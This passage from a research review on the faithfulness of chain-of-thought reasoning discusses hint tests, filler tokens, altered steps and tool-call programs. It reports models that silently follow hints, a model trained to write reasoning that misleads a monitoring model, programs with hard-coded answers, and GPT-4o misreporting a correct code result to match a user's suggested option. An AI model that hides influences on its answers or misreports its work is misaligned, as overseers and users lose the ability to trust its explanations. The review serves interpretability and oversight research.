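| Confidence rises along the chain | Some models trained by imitation | Some models trained by imitation |
| Confidence is high throughout | Models trained by reinforcement learning | Models trained by reinforcement learning |

Chains in the top row do best on the causal-use criterion, but a reader who wants to know about the hint needs those in the left-hand column. A flat line does not prove that the chain had no effect, since the chain may have confirmed an answer that the model would otherwise have abandoned. The hint also stayed in the question throughout, so these measurements cannot show how much of its effect passed through the chain and how much came directly from the question, as a transplant can. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that influence should not be used as a measure of disclosure, and the measurements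 still support that conclusion.

### The case that silent chains are only incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava, is the most developed defence of chains of thought that omit a hint that affected the answer. They argue that the hint test wrongly classes incomplete chains as unfaithful. A language model computes in many parts of its network at once, and putting that computation into a single sequence of words means leaving things out. A chain can therefore report part of the process accurately without mentioning the hint.

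They add that the hint test judges a chain by one factor chosen in advance. A chain can fail for omitting the hint even if it describes everything else correctly, or pass for mentioning a hint that had little effect. In their view, this brings the test closer to measuring plausibility, since chains score better when they contain what the researcher expects to read.

Zaman and Srivastava's evidence comes mainly from three small models and three sets of multi-step reasoning questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the correct option in worked examples and the suggested option in the real question. In every combination, at least 80% of the chains that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then tried to find out what role those chains played in producing the answer.

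In many settings, more than 20% of the silent chains passed the measure that replaces the chain with three dots, and the figure reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. Another measure trains the model to forget one reasoning step and checks whether its answer without a chain changes. For the same model, at least half of the silent chains that could be tested this way contained a step that passed.

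This is good evidence that the chains have some effect on the answers. But using it to defend their faithfulness is circular, at least for the three-dots measure, because that measure tests causal use. A chain that carries the effect of a hint without mentioning it should pass that test.

Zaman and Srivastava also calculated the hint's natural direct effect on the answer and its natural indirect effect through the chain of thought. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the professor. Which effect was larger depended on the model. For gemma-3-4b, the direct effect was significantly larger on two sets, while for Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on two.

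The pattern was clearer for the other hints. The direct effect generally dominated when the metadata contained the answer, and the indirect effect dominated with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that when the answer is stated plainly, the chain mostly justifies it, whereas a subtler signal affects the answer through the reasoning. Sometimes a chain that didn't mention the hint worked mainly by making the other options less likely.

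Results varied more among larger models. Llama-3.3-70B again had indirect effects that differed from zero. But for Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative on both sets of questions, which means the chains of thought shaped by the hint made the hinted answer less likely, and any effect in favour of that answer must have come through the direct path.

**More attempts.** If the model leaves the hint out only because a chain is a compressed report, then some of its other chains for the same question should include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* that gave the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains does so is

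faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. They averaged this over questions. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, all three curves remained nearly flat. Among the larger models, Qwen-3-32B improved with every kind of hint, though most with the professor.

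The obvious objection is that faithful@k picks out the model's best chains. If 20 chains lead to the hinted answer and two of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@10 is about 0.76, although no chain has become more informative. A person who receives one chain still has a 90% chance of getting one that doesn't mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate this and reply that random disclosure would not produce a steady rise, or such different curves for different hints. The first reply is mistaken, because the formula rises with *k* whenever some chains mention the hint and enough others do not. The second is also weak, because different base rates are enough to produce one steep curve and one flat one. If 13% of chains mentioned the professor and 0.1% mentioned the metadata, 16 independent attempts would give about 0.89 and 0.02. Zaman and Srivastava also cite the indirect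 effects, but these are evidence that chains that don't mention the hint influence the answer, which is compatible with either explanation.

The automated judge that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint was also poor at detecting mentions. It agreed with human annotations 80% of the time, but only because most chains contained no mention. When it reported a mention, it was right 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge this and repeated the tests with dots and forgotten steps on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

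That check does not cover faithful@k, which is especially sensitive to false alarms because a single one counts as a success. If the three figures describe the same sample, the judge raised a false alarm on roughly one in ten of the chains that don't mention the hint. If its errors are independent, that rate alone would produce a score above 0.8 over 16 attempts. The curves for the other hints are flat, so false alarms cannot have been this common for every hint, but the steep curve for the professor hint is hard to interpret without a better judge.

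The mediation result survives, and so does Zaman and Srivastava's modest conclusion that a hint's absence from a chain does not prove that the chain is a rationalisation added after the decision was made. They do not claim that all chains are faithful. The result is awkward for the causal-use criterion, though, because stronger evidence that chains carry the effect of an unmentioned hint is also stronger evidence that a chain can be fully in use and still leave out what changed the answer.

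### Is the hint too much to mention?

Compression best explains an omission when the missing item would take many words to include or makes little difference. A hint such as "The professor favours B" takes only a few words, and the reasoning models that Young tested typically wrote between 827 and 3,818 tokens. The length of a model's chains also had no consistent relation to how often it acknowledged hints. The model with the longest chains acknowledged 56.9% of the hints that changed its answer, while the one with the second-shortest acknowledged 84.9%.

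The size of a hint's effect varies from case to case. When a model is almost evenly divided between A and B, a minor influence can change the answer and so look decisive. A short account could then reasonably concentrate on the arguments. That would be much less reasonable in the invented example, where the hint raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.70. Hint tests would be more informative if they reported disclosure separately for weak and strong effects.

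*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* offers a simpler explanation than compression. It argues that training rewards models for correct answers and that writing down a hint rarely helps to produce one, so a model may omit the hint without trying to hide it. If this explanation is right, the hint should appear in the chain when the model has to work through it.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, tested this prediction by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models. Simple hints gave the answer outright, while complex hints required a calculation, such as assigning A = 0, B = 1 and so on, then finding the letter for (X + D) mod 4. Since X is 23 and D is 3, the result is 26 mod 4 = 2, and the hinted answer is C. With simple hints, models silently gave the hinted answer 3 to 38 percentage points more often than without a hint. With complex hints,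 the increase was never more than about 5 points, and models that followed the hint usually did the calculation in the chain of thought.

This supports reading chains for signs of difficult reasoning, such as a complicated plan. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly recommends thinking of the chain as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and regards complete faithfulness as a higher standard than most safety analyses need. But a professor's opinion, a candidate's name and a postcode are all simple inputs. A model can respond to them without writing anything down, so their influence is the least likely to appear in a scratchpad.

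### What the reader wants to know

*The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* makes the best general point in favour of chains of thought that omit the hint, which is that people don't list every influence on their decisions either. We do not usually call an explanation dishonest for that reason. Whether an omission matters depends on what the listener is trying to find out.

A student who wants to know why B might be correct can check each step of the argument in a chain of thought. If the steps are sound, it does not matter to the student that a professor's opinion led the model to look for them. A defender can also argue that the model went through these steps to reach B. The transplants support this, since the same text leads the model to B when the prompt contains no hint.

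A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion wants an independent judgment. Suppose the patient's notes contain an unsupported statement that a certain diagnosis is correct. If the model agrees and gives several clinical reasons, the doctor will naturally assume it reached the diagnosis by examining the case. But that statement may have determined which reasons the model came up with. The doctor would then be wrong to count the answer as a second opinion, even if all the reasons were true.

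Linzmayer and Elhadad tested a similar situation, but they examined final responses rather than chains of thought. They added a sentence asserting a false answer to each of 1,153 medical questions and gave the questions to three models. Between 73% and 93% of the responses did not mention the assertion. The false answer appeared in 88% of these responses for the smallest model, 72% for GPT-OSS-120B and 61% for GPT-5.4. When the added sentence was a fabricated clinical finding instead, only 2% to 15% of the responses that didn't mention it gave the false answer. So when a response doesn't mention the misleading sentence, the model may have ignored it or followed it, depending on the kind of sentence, and the doctor may not know the sentence was there.

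For the student, "incomplete" is a fair description of a nudged chain. But the doctor has drawn a false conclusion about what produced the answer, from an explanation that seemed to answer that question. Calling the chain incomplete would help only if the doctor knew what kind of thing was missing, and neither the chain nor its influence on the answer shows that. To find out, someone has to remove the statement from the notes and ask the model again.

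## Reasoning text that helps for reasons other than its meaning

A chain of thought that carries a hint's effect seems to work through its arguments, so its meaning presumably matters. But text can also change an answer when its meaning plays no part. In 1988, the philosopher Fred Dretske gave the analogy of a soprano who sings a word on a high note and shatters a glass. The word has a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that Dretske thought the content of genuine reasons, such as beliefs and desires, must itself make a difference to what people do.

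Deleting a chain of thought removes the tokens and their meaning together, so it can't separate their effects. Similarly, if a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word, the glass would have survived if she had stayed silent, so her singing passes the causal-use test. Testing whether the word mattered requires keeping the note and changing the word.

### Dots that make room for calculation

When Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots, accuracy did not rise. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can learn to benefit from such meaningless text, called filler tokens. In their main task, the model receives a list of digit groups and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13 the answer is yes, because the last three groups give 7 + 2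 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

A language model performs calculations at every token, including a dot, and later tokens can use the results. Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could solve the task:

1. Each dot adds up one pair of groups.
2. In the next layer, the same dot looks for a third group that brings the total to zero.
3. The final token checks whether any dot found one.

A small model with 34 million parameters, trained with filler dots, was right 100% of the time on lists of 12 groups. A model without dots was right only 66% of the time, which is close to chance on this task, despite five times as many training steps. On lists of six groups, dots were unnecessary. In a second task, counting matching pairs in a disguised list, the model scored 93.6% with filler dots, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

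The model needed special training to use the dots. Half of its examples for the main task contained dots, and the other half contained the written-out sum of each pair, which showed the model a calculation it could do in parallel using the dots. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. In eight of nine training runs, models also failed to learn to use the dots when the written steps depended on earlier results, as steps in human reasoning usually do.

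Pfau and colleagues then froze most of a trained model and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original number. Deleting the dots would therefore lower accuracy, so they would count as a faithful rationale under the causal-use criterion.

A row of dots is clearly not an explanation, but Pfau and colleagues point out that other text, such as "Lorem ipsum" or the question repeated, could serve the same purpose. If a model wrote a fluent argument but used its tokens for unrelated calculations, deleting the argument would have the same effect as deleting the dots, and readers would wrongly conclude that the model had reasoned as the argument describes.

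### Filler in larger models

Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer several kinds of question without written reasoning. Filler raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On questions that required adding two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, but filler placed before the question did not help.

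Brauer and colleagues tested the role of the dots by transplanting the model's stored internal state at the dots from one question to another. They used 500 pairs of questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and both questions in a pair added the same number to different facts. After the transplant, the answer to the question the state came from rose from a typical rank of 96th among the model's possible outputs to 11th. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The visible dots were identical in both questions, so the difference lay entirely in the internal state.

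In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The effect of the filler varied a great deal between models, as these five show.

| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
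| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2%, 26.2% | 33.2%, 30.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers could not insert the filler themselves through its interface, so that figure may reflect which responses they could use. Baherwani and colleagues say the gains are small compared with those from real chains of thought. They did not test ordinary reasoning text as filler, so their experiments leave open whether a fluent but irrelevant argument would also help.

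Filler can also help or harm accuracy without giving the model room to calculate. In one experiment on Qwen3-235B, filler still improved multiplication when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question. In another model, filler made of lists of animals or colours reduced multiplication accuracy almost to zero, and the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers.

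Another experiment shows how a deletion test can mislead. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to write a passage of reasoning for each of two questions, and penalised it if the first passage contained anything relevant to the second question. The model answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the first passage lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing it with one random token fully restored the accuracy. The model therefore depended on having something in that place, not on what the passage said. Deletion alone would have suggested a weak dependence on the passage's content.

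### Search traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied text that, unlike filler, has a precise meaning but describes the wrong problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Before each path, the model wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace records each cell that the search considers and its estimated distance from the goal. A program could then check whether every step of a trace was valid for the maze.

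The researchers trained some models on correct traces. For others, they shuffled the traces among the training problems, so that each maze and its correct path was paired with the search trace from a different maze. These are the results for one type of maze.

| Training examples | Correct paths | Valid traces among the correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | |
| Paths with correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
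| Paths with traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The shuffled traces were as useful as the correct ones, and sometimes more so. When the researchers trained models on one type of open, cave-like maze and tested them on another, the models with shuffled traces found 95.4% of the paths, compared with 62.1% for those with correct traces. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths later raised the model in the table's last row to 99.5%, but its traces were still never valid.

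The same training also reduced the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace in some models that had learned from correct traces. One such model went from solving 40.8% of a set of mazes to solving 63.7%, while that share fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

The benefit may come from a regular pattern in the training data, as *Position* (2025) suggests. Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they shuffled a few of the traces but recovered as the share of shuffled traces approached 100%. They also report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, so the effect is not limited to models trained from scratch on mazes.

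The table compares separately trained models and doesn't test what happens when the trace one model has written is deleted. A model trained with shuffled traces has always seen a trace before the path, so it would probably do badly if the trace were deleted and it had to give the path immediately. That would show causal use, but it wouldn't show that the model found the path by the search in its trace, because the trace describes a search through a different maze. If accuracy survived the deletion, the traces would have helped the model to learn but would no longer be needed.

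These results show that traces can help even when they are about the wrong problem. A model trained on correct traces may well still use their meaning, since nearly all of its correct paths on familiar mazes came with valid traces that led to the same path.

### Keeping the tokens and changing the meaning

To separate the two possibilities, an experimenter has to replace the reasoning text with text that means something different, and also reword it without changing its meaning. Suppose a model is asked how many pens there are in 12 boxes of 8 plus 5 loose ones. It writes "12 × 8 = 96, and then add the 5" and answers 101.

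| What the experimenter does | If the model uses the meaning | If it needs only some tokens there |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the sentence | May get it wrong | May get it wrong |
| Replaces it with dots | May get it wrong | 101 |
| Rewords it as "a dozen eights make ninety-six, plus five" | 101 | 101 |
| Changes 96 to 86 | 91 | 101 |
| Writes "12 × 8 is not 96" | Stops relying on 96 | 101 |

A model that ignores the meaning altogether will also pass a rewording test, so an unchanged answer there is only half of the evidence.

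Replacing an intermediate value with a different one helps test whether the model uses the text's meaning, because the new value implies a particular answer. Suppose the new value is 86, which implies an answer of 91. If the model answers 91, it has probably used the number as a reader would expect. If it answers 74, the strange text may have disrupted the calculation. The experimenter should also remove any line that states the final answer, since the small models Garcia tested often copied that line.

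Negation works for claims without numbers, but its prediction is less precise. A model told that 12 × 8 is not 96 might read the negation, recalculate, correctly reject the negation after getting 96 again, and answer 101.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, build the prediction of a specific answer into their definition of faithful reasoning. They trained small three-layer transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. A typical chain is

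2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

If someone changes 18 to 30, a model that reasons *stepwise* will answer 30 − 19 = 11. One that uses *skip-step* reasoning will work from the original question and still answer 96. Under the definition, a faithful model must also write the correct middle step when nobody changes it.

When the training data contained no errors, a model could predict every example perfectly either by finishing from the middle step or by starting again from the question, yet the models learned to use the middle step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, because the first method takes one operation and the second takes two. They then replaced the middle number at random in some of the training examples. The models kept using the middle step when these errors were rare, but largely ignored it above a certain error rate. That threshold depended on how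 often the question also contained errors.

At moderate error rates, a model could first learn to reason stepwise, then mix the two methods, and finally skip the middle step. Its chains looked much the same throughout. Models were less likely to skip the middle step when the question contained three operations instead of two, which made skipping harder.

### Harder questions and altered steps

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* applies a similar test to ordinary language models. The researchers took reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The alterations included changing a number, negating a factual claim and reversing a conclusion. This table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

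| Model | School mathematics | Knowledge questions | Harder reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, how often an alteration led to a wrong answer depended far more on the task than on the kind of alteration. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder, multistep arithmetic. The size of the change hardly mattered; adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it. Altering a step early in the chain caused more errors than altering one near the end.

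The study counts any wrong final answer as following the altered step, which is weaker evidence than the specific answer that the step implies. Continuations that reached wrong answers repeated more of the inserted words, which suggests that the models were using them. But two people checked a sample of cases from the harder reasoning tasks that an automatic rule had counted as following the error, and they judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them. The comparison among knowledge questions is more reliable, and there the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

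That last figure also shows that a question can be difficult either because the model does not know a fact or because it needs to perform a calculation. A model cannot work out a fact it does not know, so it may accept a false statement of that fact in the chain. It is then using the statement's meaning, but this is weak evidence that its own chains describe a calculation it needs to perform.

Unchanged answers are harder to interpret for the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, because it often seemed to notice the altered step and correct it. How often it did so depends heavily on how the judge model classifies the responses. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has responded to the content of the step, even though its answer stays the same. Experimenters should therefore read the continuation as well as compare the answers.

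*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* instead relies on deleting one sentence at a time. It reports that Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of school mathematics problems with a chain of thought and 2% without one, yet deleting any single sentence changed the answer only about 1% of the time. The study calls this "scaffolding" and concludes that the structure of the chain helps but its content does not. However, any one sentence alone was usually enough to recover the answer, so the content may have been redundant. The 2% may also reflect a failure to follow the instruction to answer directly, since Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model could do 92% of four-digit multiplications without a chain.

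By the same measure, o4-mini depended heavily on its sentences. Deleting one changed the answer in about 88% of cases on school mathematics, and shuffling them changed it in 84%. The shuffling result is more informative because shuffling keeps all the words. If the model needed only some tokens to be present, their order should matter little, though badly scrambled text might also disrupt the model for other reasons.

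### Whether hard problems require meaning

Defenders of chains of thought can reply that dots and shuffled traces are special cases, and that on a hard enough problem the model has to use what it writes. A good theoretical argument supports this. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one forward pass it can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Filler adds parallel calculations. A written result goes back in at the first layer on the next pass, so the model can keep building on earlier results for as long as it keeps writing.

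Pfau and colleagues cite proofs that even a large number of filler tokens cannot help a transformer solve problems outside a class of highly parallel ones, whereas a long enough chain of thought can. One problem outside that class is tracking a ball while someone swaps cups many times, since each swap acts on the result of the last. If a model solves such a problem for sequences of any length, its text must carry information from one step to the next.

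The experiments partly support this. Wang and colleagues' models relied more on the middle step when skipping it was harder, and Gemma and Llama followed altered steps more often on harder tasks. Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written steps on systems of equations. With written steps, each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal state just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values appeared across the layers in much the same order as when the model answered immediately. They treat this as a visual comparison on one task, but it suggests that written steps can organise the calculation in a way that dots do not.

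The maze results do not necessarily contradict the reply, even though finding a path looks like a problem with many dependent steps. The model also wrote the path one move at a time, and could have done some of the work there. In addition, the proofs concern what happens as problems grow, so they do not settle what a model can do on a grid of fixed size.

The reply is weaker for ordinary use, because a problem's difficulty depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash got 96% of four-digit multiplications right without a chain of thought, although most people would need to write down several intermediate results. A reader therefore can't tell from the problem alone whether the model needed its reasoning text. Also, the tests showing that models depend more on their text as problems get harder used models of at most 9 billion parameters, and the one model trained to imitate a reasoning model followed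 far fewer of the altered steps than the others.

A model can also need the information in a text but use it differently from how a reader would expect. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B during training for solving school mathematics problems with chains that would mislead a second model. It learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", reason badly to a wrong conclusion, and then give the first answer as its output. A reader would take "however" as a change of mind, but the model used the word to find the answer it was going to keep. Changing that first answer in the chain would probably change the output to match, so the chain could pass a value-substitution test even though readers would misunderstand it.

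## Tool calls whose results settle the answer

A model can use a word such as "however" differently from the way a reader understands it. This can't happen when an interpreter, the software that runs programs, executes a line of code, because the rules of the programming language fix what the line does. Many systems therefore have a language model pass part of its work to other software, and show the user a record of what happened. The record of a tool call has four parts:

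1. The call names the tool, such as a calculator, a search engine or an interpreter for the language Python.
2. The arguments are what the model sends to the tool, such as a sum, a search query or a whole program.
3. The result is what the tool returns.
4. The answer is what the user receives.

Asked how many pens there are in 12 boxes of 8 plus 5 loose ones, a model might send a Python interpreter this program:

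```
boxes = 12
pens_per_box = 8
loose_pens = 5
answer = boxes * pens_per_box + loose_pens
```

The interpreter returns 101. Some systems send that result straight to the user as the answer. In many others, the model reads the result on a later forward pass and writes the answer itself, so its answer may differ from the result.

### What running the program guarantees

To improve accuracy, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, write such programs and let the interpreter calculate the answers. On school mathematics problems, Codex got 72.0% right with programs and 65.6% with a chain of thought. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a much larger one, Codex got 61.2% right with programs and 23.1% with a chain of thought. In most of the cases they examined, its chain of thought was worded almost the same as for the original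 problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage method meant to provide explanations as well as accuracy. First, a language model translates the question into a chain of comments and code. Then an interpreter or a similar program runs the code to get the answer. For example, to work out how Vincent is related to Gabrielle, the model writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, and the second stage applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

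In an early version of their abstract, Lyu and colleagues called this method "faithful-by-construction". The final version claims that it guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer. This claim is justified for the step from the program to the answer. The interpreter receives only the program, so the question has no direct path to the answer. The interpreter also follows public rules, so anyone can rerun the program and trace each step, which nobody can do with the second network in a select-then-predict classifier.

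The guarantee does not cover the step from the question to the program, which Lyu and colleagues say is still opaque. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a question lists some furniture, some fridges and various vegetables, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program lists two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, a cabbage and two onions, and the interpreter adds them up to get 7. The model classified the items as vegetables or not, and the program records only the result. If the model had left out the onions, the interpreter would have returned 5, and the program would have explained that answer equally well.

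*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar method for logic puzzles, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. This condition makes the gap explicit, but correctness doesn't quite fill it, because even a correct formulation doesn't show why the model chose it. Any formulation, including a wrong one, shows how the software reached its answer.

A program can also reach the right answer from false premises. Lyu and colleagues' model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning chain included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. Human reviewers judged over 90% of the chains behind correct answers to be fully correct on most kinds of question, but only 66.7% on the general-knowledge questions, which included this one. Some of those judgements were mistaken, but a bad chain could easily lead to the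 right answer because the questions were yes-or-no.

Readers who do not program will rely mostly on the comments and variable names, but the interpreter ignores comments and treats names as arbitrary labels. If someone renamed "pens_per_box" to "price" throughout the pens program, the result would still be 101. Lyu and colleagues do not require the comments to match the code in their main experiments. When they removed the comments from the examples in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed on three of four sets of questions but fell clearly on the fourth, which covered family relationships. Comments can therefore help a model write its code. But editing a comment in the finished program cannot change the answer, so the guarantee covers only the code.

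### Giving the last step to a tool

A tool can also take over just the last step of a longer process. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested how much difference this makes. They chose four tasks in which a model writes a structured rationale and a fixed rule determines the decision:

- marking chemistry answers with a checklist
- judging factual claims from the answers to yes-or-no questions
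- checking statements about a table with a database query
- predicting a program's output from a step-by-step trace

Because the rule is fixed, every edit to the rationale has only one correct result. Suppose a checklist has items worth 2, 3 and 3 marks, and a model ticks the first two and gives a mark of 5. If the experimenter then ticks the third, the mark should become 8.

Somov and colleagues tested 12 models with public weights. They measured how often a model's decision matched its own rationale, then how often it matched both before and after an edit. On three of the tasks, the second rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. On statements about tables, the gap was only about 7 points, but decisions matched the models' own queries less than a third of the time even on the first measure.

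| Model and task | Matched before the edit | Matched before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, chemistry marking | 70% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, factual claims | 85% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B, program traces | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B, program traces | 74% | 16% |

The largest model did worst on program traces, probably because it could work out the output from the original code, which was still in the prompt. Models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one, so a doctor or teacher who corrects a model's checklist may not fix its decision.

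The researchers then gave eight of the models a tool that applied the fixed rule, so the models only had to send it the ticks and no longer had to add up the marks. In most cases the gap fell below 3 points. On factual claims, where one model's gap in this comparison had been 63 points, no model's gap was larger than 3. The main exceptions were two small models that had trouble with the chemistry checklists and had gaps of 26 and 18 points.

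Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule without help. That is plausible for chemistry marks, which are weighted sums, but less convincing for factual claims, because combining a few yes-or-no answers is easy. The researchers themselves suggest that models tend to keep a verdict on a claim once they have chosen it, and attribute the failures on program traces to models bypassing the trace.

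The tool also changed what the test measured. Somov and colleagues counted the tool's result as the decision, so a model passed if it copied the edited checklist into the tool's arguments, even if it then told the user something else. The tool ensures causal use largely by making the decision in place of the model.

Suppose the model ticks more items on the checklist for students who write fluent English. The tool will still add up the marks correctly, and changing a tick will still change the total, but fluency will not appear on the checklist. The experiment could not reveal fluency's influence because the experimenters set the ticks themselves, just as someone replaced the sentence by hand in the loan case.

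Somov and colleagues also tried to make models follow edits without a tool. Telling the models to prioritize the edited rationale had mixed effects. Training them on examples of decisions that followed the edits worked better overall, but not for Qwen3-8B on factual claims. There, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of its decisions that matched its unedited checklists rose from 72% to 93%. But the share of cases in which its decisions matched the checklist both before and after an edit stayed at about 30%. Agreement between a model's rationale and its answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on the rationale.

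### Programs that only return an answer

A model can call an interpreter without using it to work anything out. It could calculate the number of pens internally and then send the one-line program "answer = 101".

| What the experimenter does | Program that calculates | Program that only returns a value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101 | 101 |
| Deletes the program | No answer | No answer |
| Changes a number | 113 (after changing 8 to 9) | 113 (after changing 101 to 113) |

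Both programs pass the causal-use test. The first shows a calculation that leads from the facts in the question to the answer. The second shows only that the interpreter returned 101 because the program contained 101, so the user can't learn from it how the model arrived at that number.

Such programs are common. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) studied Program of Thought, a method similar to PAL in which a model writes a new program for each question. A language model identified the questions that a program could usefully solve, as opposed to tasks such as understanding emotions. Even on sets made up mostly of suitable questions, more than half of the programs that Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote contained a hard-coded answer, meaning that the model wrote the answer into the program instead of having the program calculate it.

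Hard-coding can be harder to spot when the program is longer than a single line. In one example, the question asks how many large objects in a picture are in front of one object and behind another. The program sets two counts to zero, describes the picture in comments, sets the counts to 2 and 1, and returns 3, though the correct answer was 1. The program looks like a calculation, but the finding and counting happened elsewhere. The comments are in effect a chain of thought placed inside a program. They may have led the model to the two counts, but the interpreter skipped them, so running the code provides no evidence that they did.

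To prevent this, Stein and colleagues have the model first extract the relevant facts from the question, then write a program that takes them as input. A checker looks for hard-coded answers and other faults, and the model tries again if there are any. This method removed up to 75.6% of the hard-coded programs. Where it fixed hard-coding, accuracy rose by only 5.2 percentage points, compared with 20 points where it fixed invalid syntax. The hard-coded answers were apparently not much less accurate than calculated ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might never notice them.

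Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction of facts is still not guaranteed to be faithful. A model could make its decision when it chooses the data rather than in the program, for example by listing the three objects it had already decided to count. The program would really count them, but the user would not know why the model listed those three.

Programs that skip the calculation are different from programs that calculate clumsily. *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025) used an automatic classifier to sort programs for mathematics problems. On a set of school problems, 16% of the programs from StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, returned a result with no working. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 more often used brute force, trying possible values one after another until one fit, in 20% and 26% of their programs respectively.

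Al-Khalili and colleagues criticise both kinds of program for not using mathematical rules, but the two are very different as explanations. A brute-force search shows exactly how the interpreter found the answer, while a program with no working leaves that out.

### Code written after someone suggests an answer

Hints can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning text. An experiment described in a forum post tested whether running code would prevent this, using GPT-4o and 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. The model answered each question in words and in Python, with and without a user's suggestion of which option was correct. Its accuracies were as follows.

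| | No suggestion | With a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 88.2% | 83.0% |
| Running Python code | 95.8% | 90.7% |

Code made GPT-4o more accurate, but the suggestion lowered accuracy by about 5 points either way. It affected the Python answers in two ways.

More often, GPT-4o wrote correct code and then misreported the result. One question was about the probability that four students chosen at random from a class of 28 would include at least two of the three best at geography. The code returned about 0.0452, the correct answer (37/819). GPT-4o then converted it to 51/3448, the option the user had suggested, although that fraction is about 0.0148.

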